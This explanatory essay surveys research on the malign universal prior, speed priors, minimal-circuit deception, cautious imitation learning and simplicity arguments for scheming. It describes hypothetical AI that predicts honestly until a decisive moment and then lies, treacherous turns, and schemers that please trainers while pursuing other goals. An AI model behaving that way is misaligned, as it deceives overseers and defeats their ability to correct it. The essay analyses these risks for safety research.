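If the simulators never interfere, their simulation's predictions match the real world and do no harm. If they plan to interfere, the program also has to specify when. Wyeth combines all the possible times into one hypothesis, in which physics is normal until the simulators intervene at some unknown pivotal moment. Each pivotal moment that passes normally is evidence against this hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives each moment a 50 per cent chance of an intervention, it loses one bit every time nothing happens, and a 20-bit lead disappears after 20 moments. If the chance is 1 per cent, the lead disappears after about 1,400 moments.

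Dai pointed out that Adversaria could keep replacing its simulations. After intervening in one, the simulators can stop it and use the computers for a new one, starting from a copy of Predictoria in which nobody has interfered. There would always be fresh simulations that matched the record so far, and their total weight need not fall over time.

Wyeth replies that this can't continue forever, because an intervention is likely only at moments with short descriptions. Fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> moments, or about two million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. That is at most about 0.2 per cent of the first billion moments and 0.0002 per cent of the first trillion. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation where someone interferes. But description lengths grow very slowly with time, so the fear of Adversaria could affect its decisions for many years,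 especially around important moments.

A predictor can learn in this way only if events test its predictions. When simulators promise a reward for obedience and nothing arrives, an obedient AI discovers that it was wrong, though by then it may have done something irreversible, such as replacing itself with an AI that serves the simulators. Threats are harder to test. Filan mentions a version of the attack in which the AI expects terrible consequences if it departs from a certain policy. An AI that believes this never departs, so it never finds out that the threat was empty.

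### Looking for yourself in the world

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, without singling out any observer. The AI knows its own program and looks for places in that universe where the program is running. If the universe runs the program on certain observations, the hypothesis predicts that the AI will see them.

"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the theory handles ignorance. An AI inside a universe can't hold a complete model of it, since the model would have to include both the AI and the model itself. The AI therefore works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. Suppose a bet pays 10 if the next bit is a 1, and the set allows any probability for this from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst expected payment is 3, so the AI would rather have a guaranteed payment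 of 4. If it had averaged the probabilities, it would have valued the bet at 5 and taken it.

Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. $\Phi$ is the set of possible histories, and $\Gamma$ is the set of possible assignments of outputs to all programs. The history and the outputs are connected. If you run a program whose output you don't know, you are uncertain about both the output and the number that will appear on your screen, but you know they will be the same.

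This connection lets the AI find itself. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as the input and two possible outputs, "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". For each output, it keeps only the distributions that rule out the other one and checks what they imply about the physical universe. If the universe looks the same in both cases, the AI has no reason to think that anything in it runs the program on that input. If no history is possible in both cases, something in the universe definitely runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the two cases partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

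Kosoy calls the general version of this test the *bridge transform*. It turns a belief about $\Phi \times \Gamma$ into a belief about $\Phi \times 2^\Gamma \times \Gamma$. The added factor, $2^\Gamma$, records what the physical universe reveals about the outputs of programs, and so which programs it is running.

The test is part of the AI's method and is the same for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis has to include its own extraction rule. In the earlier example, the simulator hypothesis needed 50 more bits for its longer laws and 50 for the simulators' choice of target, but saved 200 on the rule for reading out the observations. Without that saving, the ordinary hypothesis is ahead. As a rough guide, the simulator hypothesis could still win if the simulators' laws were much simpler than ours.

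The number of copies doesn't matter either, because a universe runs the AI's program on a given input or it doesn't. Kosoy defends this with an example. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies, and they still do if someone puts them side by side. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and there is no clear point between these cases at which two copies become one. On this view, a million identical simulations of Matolcsi's Oracle would count for no more than one.

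### How much of the effect remains

Kosoy says her theory removes the astronomical advantage of hostile hypotheses but doesn't eliminate them. Christiano agreed that removing extraction rules takes away one of their advantages, but thought the agents would still gain by concentrating on decisions that matter. Kosoy wanted to combine physicalism with a safeguard that stops the AI from acting when it has serious doubts. Christiano pointed out that this safeguard is useless if the hostile hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the true hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. The comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests that this could be difficult. Data quickly eliminate the many useless hypotheses but may take a long time to separate the few that predict well, and a simple hostile predictor doesn't leave the true hypothesis a margin of 500 bits.

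Kosoy replied by asking what a hostile hypothesis would still explain better than the true one. Without extraction rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and the simulators' interest in a particular AI doesn't help to explain those. She conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalists who live in the same universe will come to agree. Robert Aumann proved a theorem of this kind for people who share a prior, but Cartesian predictors don't share one, since each has a prior about its own observations. So an AI and its makers could see the same evidence and disagree about whether they were in a simulation, as the Oracle and the farmer did.

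If it is true, it distinguishes deception from a correct belief in simulators. Suppose the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had exactly the value that simulators prefer, and nothing else explained it. Kosoy thinks an AI would then be right to reason about simulators, and its makers would have the same reason to. But if the only evidence is that the AI finds itself in an important position, the belief comes from the way a Cartesian predictor scores its hypotheses, and nobody else has grounds to share it.

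A less drastic change would be to keep the Cartesian prior and give the predictor a model of itself. In the 2025 discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant argued that this could be enough. Simulators gain something only from an AI they can influence, so an AI that knew it would never give in could infer that nobody would bother to simulate it, and give the simulation hypothesis a probability close to zero. Another participant answered that the AI needs beliefs about its situation before it can reason like this, and gets them from the same prior. The AI wouldn't recognize the hostile hypotheses as an attack, because they would be its beliefs about the world, and it can't choose its actions independently of its beliefs.

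A self-model doesn't shorten the extraction rule either. A universal predictor could forecast its own actions along with its observations, but its hypotheses would still have to reproduce the data stream at one particular machine, and locating that machine would take as many bits as before.

A Cartesian AI might also discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses. AIXI couldn't, because the hypothesis has to include the AI's own program, and an uncomputable agent has no program of finite length. Kosoy thinks an AI with a powerful enough computer might manage it by running a short version of itself. The hypothesis would in effect be an agent whose goal is to make itself a likely hypothesis. It might protect the AI better against simulators, but its goal would differ from that of the AI's makers, so it could cause new trouble.

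## Priors that charge for time, and other repairs

Running a world whose inhabitants evolve, spread and study other worlds takes an enormous number of steps, but the universal prior doesn't take running time into account. An obvious repair is to give less weight to programs that take longer to run. This changes only the weight of each hypothesis, which is still a program that prints the predictor's observations, unlike in Kosoy and Appel's physicalism.

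### Two speed priors

A speed prior has to penalize a program's length as well as its running time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that weights based on time alone would not add up to a finite total, since infinitely many programs can have the same running time.

Schmidhuber defined his version using a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program of up to $i$ bits, and a program of length $\ell$ gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. A 200-bit program that needs 10<sup>60</sup> steps doesn't finish until phase 400. Later phases count for less, so a program that finishes late contributes little.

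Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum covers the programs that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. They also propose a variant that counts the length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

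Dividing by $t$ is the same as adding $\log_2 t$ bits to the program, so under the variant, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the running time must quadruple to have the same effect as one extra bit, so his prior is more tolerant of short, slow programs.

Both priors still predict well. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence within $n^2$ steps. The usual dominance argument then bounds the variant's total log loss on those bits by $\ell + 2\log_2 n$, and for a million bits the second term is only about 40. Filan and colleagues prove that the variant also predicts well when the source is random, if a computer can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove good prediction only on deterministic sequences.

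### What 10<sup>60</sup> steps cost

A program that runs a universe for 10<sup>60</sup> steps pays

$$\log_2 10^{60} = 60 \times 3.32 \approx 199 \text{ bits}$$

for its time. That is a penalty of 10<sup>60</sup> in weight, which would be decisive against a rival of about the same length that finished quickly. But a fast rival is probably much longer. The lengths in this comparison are invented:

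| Program | Length | Steps | Length + log time | Twice length + log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World with agents who print the record | 300 | 10<sup>60</sup> | 499 | 799 |
| Intended model | 400 | 10<sup>60</sup> | 599 | 999 |
| Fast predictor that simulates no universe | 10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10,040 | 20,040 |
| Million-bit record written out in full | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1,000,020 | 2,000,020 |

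Under the variant, the agents keep their 100-bit lead over the intended model, because both programs simulate a universe and receive the same time penalty for it. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the lead doubles to 200 bits. The fast predictor's time penalty is 159 bits smaller than the agents', but its length penalty is 9,700 bits larger.

The agents may well need more time than the intended model, since they have to take control of their world, work out its physics and simulate other worlds before they can print anything useful. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that a speed prior could reduce their weight for this reason. If the agents need 10<sup>20</sup> times as many steps as it takes to simulate our universe, they lose another 66 bits, but would still be 34 bits ahead of the intended model under the variant.

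Filan and colleagues prove that, under a speed prior, strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$. This result is weaker than it seems because it applies to strings rather than to the programs that print them. A program with a camera's million-bit record written into it can print the record in a few million steps, so the record counts as quick to compute even if the shortest program for it simulates a universe.

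A much steeper penalty would exclude the agents. If the penalty were one bit per trillion steps, it would come to 10<sup>48</sup> bits for a program that runs for 10<sup>60</sup> steps. That would also exclude the intended model, and the predictor would have to rely on programs that take shortcuts. The logarithmic penalty avoids this because it adds only about 200 bits to the predictor's possible loss before it learns to predict a slow universe accurately, but a penalty that small doesn't exclude the agents either.

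Speed priors also remove an obstacle for the agents. Nostalgebraist objected that agents in a computable world can't calculate the universal prior, but a speed prior is computable. According to Filan and colleagues, calculating Schmidhuber's prior takes at most exponential time in general and the variant at most doubly exponential time, and neither can be calculated in polynomial time. That is impractical for us, but agents with a huge computer could at least calculate short forecasts exactly.

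### Capping length and time

One can also set hard limits instead of a gradual penalty. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes choosing a program length $N$ and a running time $T$, then giving equal weight to every $N$-bit program that runs for at most $T$ steps. This predictor is computable because it runs finitely many programs and can stop each one after $T$ steps.

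Equal weights still favour simplicity, by the same counting as in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of the universal prior: a predictor $P^*$ that needs only $k$ bits has a share of at least $2^{-k}$. Dominance then gives a familiar bound. For any $P^*$ within both limits,

$$\text{loss of the capped predictor} - \text{loss of } P^* \le K(P^*)$$

where $K(P^*)$ is the length of $P^*$ in this scheme. The participant uses this as a model of advanced AI because finite, computable things are easier to reason about.

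As nostalgebraist noted, a time limit excludes worlds that contain agents but are slow to simulate, even if their laws are short. But someone replied to the proposer that the limit will usually rule out our own universe too, because simulating it takes so much computation. The surviving programs would then not be hypotheses about the world in the scientific sense, and the bound would compare the predictor only with the best efficient approximation. The proposer was content with that, because most science outside particle physics already consists of finding approximations that take less computation than the underlying theory, and the proposer only wanted a computable predictor that worked well.

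The critic also wanted a predictor with no goals of its own and doubted that the limits ensured this. A program could be a short, efficient learning method that picks up facts about the world from the data, instead of growing an agent from laws of physics.

Suppose the best fixed model of the data is 10,000 bits long. A 500-bit learning program that happens to work in a language better suited to this world might lose 8,000 bits while it learns and none afterward. Its length and loss total 8,500 bits, 1,500 fewer than the fixed model. The proposer expected a general learner to be an inefficient way to write any particular model, but the critic thought it could easily be the shorter option for a moderately complex world. A time limit doesn't exclude such a learner, though whether it would have goals is a separate question. Kosoy likewise thinks that her version of the attack can work against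 speed priors.

### A false prediction that the bound allows

The proposer answered that the error bound would constrain any such program. But the bound limits the total loss over all predictions, so a program can stay within it and still make a false prediction at the worst possible moment.

Suppose that after a million steps the data have eliminated every program except H and D. H is 1,000 bits long and predicts the whole sequence correctly. D is 980 bits long, contains agents, and predicts perfectly for the first million steps. At step 1,000,001, when somebody is about to act on the forecast, D predicts a 0 with certainty, but the true bit is a 1.

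Over the first million steps the mixture loses about 980 bits, mostly while the wrong programs are dropping out. H and D have both fitted everything, so D still has 2<sup>20</sup> times the weight of H, and the mixture gives the true bit a probability of about one in a million. That costs it 20 bits, and the total is now

$$980 + 20 = 1{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

which is exactly what the bound permits. Spread over a million steps, the false prediction adds 0.00002 bits to the average loss. D then disappears, and the mixture never makes another mistake.

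A longer record would not have helped, because the odds between D and H would have been the same if D had waited for a billion steps instead of a million. The bound does limit how often this can happen. That is useful protection if mistakes do little harm, but it does not help if a single mistake is irreversible.

The critic had made this point in general terms: a program with goals can wait any length of time before it lies. It could also lie about actions that the user would then be unlikely to take, so no later observation would test the forecast. The critic said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why error bounds rule out such programs. The proposer restated the bound and offered to discuss it on a call.

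### Whether the smallest circuit can hide an agent

If a logarithmic penalty on time is too weak, selecting for efficiency alone might do better. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano took the smallest *Boolean circuit* that solves a problem as the ideal case. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND and NOT, with no loops. Each gate operates only once, so a circuit that imitated a world for 10<sup>60</sup> successive steps would need at least 10<sup>60</sup> gates. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts, for example, his own behaviour to some level of accuracy could be an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal.

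He suspected that it could not. Such an agent has to work out that it should predict well. A circuit that went straight to the prediction would save the gates used for that reasoning, and it could never decide to stop predicting well. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because nobody has an exact definition of such an agent. The agent's reasoning may also be so entangled with the useful work, perhaps even encrypted, that no efficient method could extract the smaller circuit, even though it exists.

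Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit is not necessarily safe.

1. Take a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a good average score doesn't store a solution to each. It searches for a good method when it meets a task and then runs that method. The tasks might be of the form "classify this image, given these examples".
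2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a method that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the $n$ tasks into a single big task $T^*$, which starts by picking one of them at random and never switches to another. A circuit $\pi$ then has an expected score on the big task equal to its average score on the separate ones:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} V_{T_k}(\pi)$$

4. The requirement for the big task is therefore the same as the requirement for the collection, and the same circuit is the smallest that meets it.
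5. That circuit sometimes runs a deceptive method, so the smallest circuit for the big task is deceptive.

The argument works because the fastest search doesn't find the fastest method. Suppose a search with a million gates finds a method that takes 10,000 gates to run, while a search that finds a 1,000-gate method needs six million gates. The smallest circuit uses the smaller search, although the method it finds is ten times as large as it could be, and the extra gates leave room for reasoning about something other than the task. Hubinger calls the missing property "forwarding the guarantee", meaning that selecting for small circuits would have to make those circuits select for small circuits too.

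The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on steps 1 and 2. One commenter observed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, or anything about deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks has some property on one of them, so does the smallest circuit for a single combined task. The converse is trivial, since a collection may contain only one task, so the argument turns one open problem into an equivalent one.

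Another commenter disputed step 1, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution down, but the smallest circuit is the best of all possible circuits, including those nobody could find. It could identify the task and run a built-in solution. Hubinger replied that a table of solutions grows with every task, whereas a learning method stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of any one of a vast number of bowl-shaped functions, where it is hard to see what would beat moving downhill step by step. The commenter accepted that a plain table would be larger, but still expected the smallest circuit to consist of very good rules of thumb for the problem, with no general search.

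Later work has not settled the matter. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to find a penalty whose guarantee about the whole also covers its parts. James Lucassen tried allowing only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate's output goes to one place. The parts can't share components, so if one part were larger than necessary, the whole circuit would be too. But a tree has to recalculate a value each time that value is used. If each of 30 successive stages uses the previous result twice, the tree calculates the first value 2<sup>30</sup> times, or about a billion. Lucassen concluded that the restriction would probably destroy any ability to generalise.

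Others defended milder penalties. Paul Colognese, in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022), argues that programs need computation to plan deception. He would rather penalize average running time than maximum running time. If hard inputs need 1,000 steps and easy ones need 100, a limit of 1,000 leaves 900 steps for scheming on every easy input, whereas a penalty on the average counts those steps. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned mixture of speed and simplicity penalties can largely prevent a prior from selecting deceptive programs. It proposes giving a model more and more computing time until it performs acceptably, in the hope that an honest model does so first. The 2022 review argues that this may fail because an honest and a deceptive model might both become possible at the same increase. By 2024 Hubinger no longer thought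 that selecting for small circuits would eliminate deception, and he expected to learn more from experiments.

### Choosing the machine unpredictably

Xu estimates that agents gain 20 to 30 bits by targeting users whose universal machine happens to give the agents' world a short description. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that users could try to prevent this by using very precise historical data to choose the machine, so that nobody can predict the choice without simulating that history in detail.

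Suppose a user tosses 30 coins to pick one of about a billion machines, and only one of them gives a particular civilisation's world a short program. If the civilisation's members could tell who will draw that machine, they would write only for those users. If they can't, they have to write for everyone who might draw it, about a billion times as many users, and they lose 30 bits, which cancels this advantage entirely. They keep the 10 bits that Xu allows for aiming at important decisions, and any lead they have because their world is simpler than the intended model.

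The repair assumes that the agents don't have enough compute to simulate the user's history. If they do, they can see which machine each simulated user draws and choose their targets accordingly, so the coins don't help. Xu also mentions that civilisations might coordinate acausally. A single civilisation may not care about a user it will probably fail to influence. But if each machine favours some civilisation, a group of civilisations could agree to act for one another, which would give each a reason to try. Each member would still have to spread its effort over all the users.

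Randomising the choice of machine can also hurt the user, because a machine drawn from an unrestricted list may have an absurd hypothesis built into it or need a very long program for the intended model. Restricting the list to machines that can simulate one another with short programs avoids this, but a world with a short program on one of them also has a fairly short program on all the others, so randomising reduces the agents' influence less.

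### Acting only where the leading models agree

In the example with H and D, the mixture failed because it followed the heavier program when the two disagreed. A more cautious predictor could ask someone when the programs disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm with a proof. Its first author is the Michael Cohen who argued with Christiano about output channels.

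Their program learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It has a list of models $\pi$, each of which gives the probability of the human's next action given everything that has happened so far, and it updates their weights $w$ whenever the human acts. The list can include every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, weighted by program length. At each step the imitator does the following.

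1. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action $a$, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of these leading models gives to $a$, and performs $a$ with that probability.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act.

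If three leading models give an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and give the only alternative 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the imitator performs the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, the lowest probability each was given, and asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.3. Suppose H and D are models of the human that have agreed for a million steps. At the decisive moment, H is certain that the human would refuse, and D is certain that the human would approve. The lowest probability for each option is then zero, so the imitator has to ask. The human refuses, which rules out D before it has caused anything except a question.

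As long as the true model $\pi^d$ is among the leaders, the imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the human would. The theorem that matters most here says how likely this is:

$$P(\pi^d \text{ is always among the leading models}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

where $w(\pi^d)$ is the weight of the true model at the start. The reason is that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the data really come from $\pi^d$, the expected value of 1 divided by its current weight never rises above its starting value, so the weight has only a small chance of ever falling far below where it began. The condition is therefore that $\alpha$ must be well below $w(\pi^d)$. With a starting weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> and $\alpha$ at 2<sup>−30</sup>, the true model drops out with a probability of at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.1 per cent.

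An imitator that always asked would satisfy this easily. Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove that asking becomes rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

The total is finite, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero. But with two actions and the same weights as before, the right side is about 6 × 10<sup>34</sup>.

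The algorithm can perform far better than this. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent, and $\alpha$ was 10<sup>−14</sup>. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem allows a total of roughly 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. However, none of the models was deceptive.

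The weak point of this defence against agents in the prior is that someone has to estimate the true model's weight to set $\alpha$, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on how. If the true model is a 1,000-bit program, its starting weight is about 2<sup>−1000</sup>. Watching the human first can help, because the weights at the end of that period can serve as the starting weights, and the true model's weight rises quickly if most of the wrong models make different predictions. But hostile models would imitate the human perfectly during this time. If they are 20 bits ahead of the true model, an $\alpha$ of 2<sup>−30</sup> is small enough, but if they are 400 bits ahead, $\alpha$ has to be below 2<sup>−400</sup>, and the imitator must consider so many strange models that it may ask about nearly everything. Kosoy raised the same dilemma about an AI that stops when it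 has doubts.

The theorems also assume that the true model is on the list, but no program describes a real person exactly. If all the leading models are wrong about the human in the same way, their predictions match and the imitator acts without asking. Cohen and colleagues find it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a certain kind of disaster if the best approximation on the list rarely does, but they leave the proof to later work.

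## From the universal prior to trained neural networks

Nobody can compute the universal prior, but training a neural network also involves choosing among hypotheses that fit the same data. A neural network is a long formula that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, usually by a method called stochastic gradient descent. Many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but give different outputs for new inputs. Training tends to find some of these settings rather than others, and this tendency, called its *inductive bias*, acts as a prior.

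### Random weights in place of random bits

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives an example that he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. All the blue objects in the training data have one shape and all the red ones have another, so a network can learn to sort them by colour or by shape. Swapping the colours after training shows which rule the network learned. It always learns to sort by colour, although shape fits the training data just as well.

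To compare this with the universal prior, draw all the weights at random and ask how often the untrained network happens to compute a function $f$:

$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta}\,[\,f_\theta = f\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f_\theta$ for the function they produce. Discarding every draw that gets a training example wrong gives a posterior, just as conditioning the universal prior discards programs that conflict with the data. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. If a function needs only a few of the weights, the others can take almost any value, so the function gets a high probability for much the same reason as a short program, which has many padded copies.

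Gradient descent may favour functions similar to those found by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how likely each method was to find a given function, and Hubinger reports that the probabilities were fairly similar. He takes this as evidence of *low path dependence*, meaning that similar training runs reach the same solution whatever happens early on. Networks that learn arithmetic also provide evidence for this, since some seem to make no progress for a long time and then settle on exactly the right algorithm. But copies of the language model BERT that had the same further training sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests high path dependence. In 2022 Hubinger considered both possible and leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

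Even if the analogy holds, an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of calculation for each output. A language model that writes out its reasoning gets more steps, but far fewer than the 10<sup>60</sup> that a simulated universe might need. Trained networks therefore can't simulate the worlds in Christiano's 2016 argument, and any agent in one must arise some other way.

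### A better prior inside a worse one

In 2020 Christiano restated his concern in a form that doesn't need simulated worlds. Our real beliefs can get weight in a universal prior directly, through a program that describes the world, or indirectly, through a program that works out a better prior and then uses it to find the description. The indirect route is similar to the "exec" command in python^10. Christiano admits that there is no sharp line between the two routes.

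He expected the indirect route to give shorter programs for realistic data, because "draw a random program" is not a very good prior. An agent with time to think can improve on it before seeing any data. It can ignore worlds that don't explain its existence and worlds where its actions don't matter, and it can choose a more sensible language for its hypotheses. Suppose the agent's program is 2,000 bits longer than the fixed parts of a direct program, but the agent's prior saves 5,000 bits in describing the world. The indirect program is then 3,000 bits shorter overall.

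Neural networks have very broad priors too, and Christiano thought the same might happen in them. Training might find an agent that predicts well because it wants to. One danger is that such an agent generalises badly to questions whose answers nobody can check. Christiano thought this could put AI that serves people's real interests at a disadvantage, because other AI might never need to answer those questions. The other danger is a treacherous turn, in which an agent predicts well only for as long as someone is checking. Agents with very different goals could all find this useful, so the simplest one might want something unrelated to its task. Christiano was unsure how serious either danger was in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that they would matter.

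He had considered many ways to contain these agents, and by then he preferred to remove their advantage. If the outer system already used the best prior it could, an agent inside couldn't outperform the system by thinking of a better one. Because every real system has limited computing power, he required only a prior that the network could not predictably improve on.

A commenter doubted that even the right prior would be enough. The commenter argued that agents elsewhere would still gain from the anthropic update, so the right prior might give more weight to simulators than to the ordinary world. When other readers asked about the simulation argument, Christiano said he had wanted to leave it aside because it complicates the subject so much.

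### Learning a prior from people

A companion post, *Learning the prior* (2020), describes how to build such a system. Let $D$ be a collection of past questions $x$ with their answers $y$, and $D^*$ a set of important questions about the coming years. The usual method trains a network on $D$ and applies it to $D^*$, which relies on the network's own prior. That prior might favour the smallest weights or whatever gradient descent finds most easily, and neither preference is much like the judgement of a sensible person who has studied $D$. Christiano approaches the full problem in stages.

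1. If there are few data and few questions, a person can study $D$ and answer every question in $D^*$.
2. If $D^*$ is too large for this, the person answers a random sample of its questions. A network learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest. The network now only has to generalise to questions from the same pool, while the person does the harder job of applying lessons from the past to the future.
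3. If $D$ is also too large to read, the system looks for a text $Z$, a few pages of background material such as forecasting models, assumptions and numerical estimates. The person judges how plausible $Z$ is and says what they would predict for a given question if $Z$ were true.
4. A network $f(y \mid x, Z)$ learns to imitate these conditional predictions. At the same time, the system searches for the text that gives the highest value of

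$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

5. The network then answers the questions in $D^*$ on the assumption that the winning text is true.

The two terms are how plausible the text is and how well the network predicts the past data when given the text. Suppose the person gives one text a prior of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and the network using it gives all the past answers together a probability of 2<sup>−500</sup>. A second text has a prior of 2<sup>−60</sup> but raises the probability of the answers to 2<sup>−430</sup>. Their scores in bits are −520 and −490, so the second text scores 30 bits higher. The person never has to consider more than one past question at a time.

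In the discussion, Christiano compares the person to the programming language of a universal prior and $Z$ to the program. The weight of a hypothesis about simulators in a simple world would therefore depend on the person's opinion of it, however short its code is.

A few pages that one person can read won't compete with a large network, so Christiano wanted $Z$ to grow into something like a library. Two AI models might debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to a human judge. Or a person could break the question into parts and give them to AI assistants, a method called amplification. If the library became too long to write down, another network could produce any part of it on request. The search would then be over compact codes for whole libraries, because searching over the texts themselves would be too hard.

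The safety problem remains at the second stage. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a network could give a catastrophic answer very rarely and at random. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so on each question, trains on 1,000 human answers, and then answers 10,000 more questions from the same pool. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed, saying that his method was meant to get the average answer right and that something else would have to deal with failures too rare to appear in training.

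Another reader asked how anyone could learn a safe prior with a system whose own prior might be malign, since agents able to influence the system would also want to influence the prior it learned. Christiano later wondered whether he had only restated the original problem. To compete with an ordinary network, $Z$ has to contain everything the network learned from $D$, so it might have to look a lot like the network's weights, which nobody can read.

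The proposal led to further work. A narration published by BlueDot Impact presents a simplified version called *imitative generalisation*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reconstructs the idea to explain problems that a later post on a "smooth prior" had raised.

### A short goal and a good deal of reasoning

Other researchers reached a similar worry by asking which network is simplest. A *schemer* is a model that does well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. During training, a schemer behaves exactly like a model with the goal its trainers intended, so only the inductive bias can favour one over the other.

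Hubinger compares three models that all understand what the trainers want. The first has the trainers' goal written into it. The second has a pointer, such as "do whatever these people intend", and uses its knowledge to work out what that means. He compares this model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The duckling's rule is short and usually leads it to its mother, but it fails if a human hatched the egg, and a pointer that never fails may need a much longer specification. The third model is the schemer, which has some unrelated long-term goal. It works out that it should please the trainers for now and uses everything it knows about them to do that.

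Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, explains how Hubinger turns this into a comparison of lengths. The description length of each model is roughly

$$K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{planning method}) + K(\text{goal})$$

If the first two terms are the same for all three, only the goal matters. Many long-term goals would give a model reason to please its trainers, so a schemer can have whichever is shortest, whereas a model with the intended goal must have that particular one. The schemer also has to reason about what the trainers want, but Hubinger argues that it can do this afresh each time it runs. This takes computation and may slow the model down, but it adds nothing to the weights. Likewise, agents in a simulated world could work out a camera's record without having it written into their program.

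The two arguments differ in most other respects:

| | Christiano's 2016 argument | Simplicity argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the agent | Evolution in a simulated world | Training |
| What it has to reproduce | A sensor's record | Answers that do well in training |
| How it finds out what to produce | By studying other worlds | From the knowledge any capable model needs |
| Where its output goes | Unknown, so it has to guess | Straight to the network's users |
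| Whom it influences | A predictor in another world | People in its own world |
| Running time | Unlimited | What the network can do |

The simplicity argument therefore needs no acausal influence, no beacons and no theory of which civilisations exist. But a few dozen bits of physics are not enough to produce the agent in a neural network. The network has to hold the world model and the planning method in its weights, and training has to put them there. The argument rests on the assumption that a capable network will have both anyway, so only the extra length of the goal matters.

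### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith finds most discussions of this argument too vague about simplicity. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a programming language, so the result again depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith doesn't know whether the constant in the invariance theorem is small enough to ignore here. He prefers to count the parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. He also warns against calling a hypothesis "simple" merely because it has a high prior probability, since that would make it trivially true that simple hypotheses are likely.

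His first estimate is generous to the schemer. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each then takes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6 \text{ parameters}$$

A schemer needs the concept too, because it has to understand what its trainers want, so any saving can come only from using a different concept as the goal once the network already has both. Even if a schemer didn't need the concept, leaving it out would save at most a millionth of the network.

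Perhaps the network stores its concepts in something like a numbered list, and early entries take fewer bits to look up. With 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a million billion, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits for an average entry. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the network's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small. A schemer may also need extra parameters to reason about training, which could cancel the saving.

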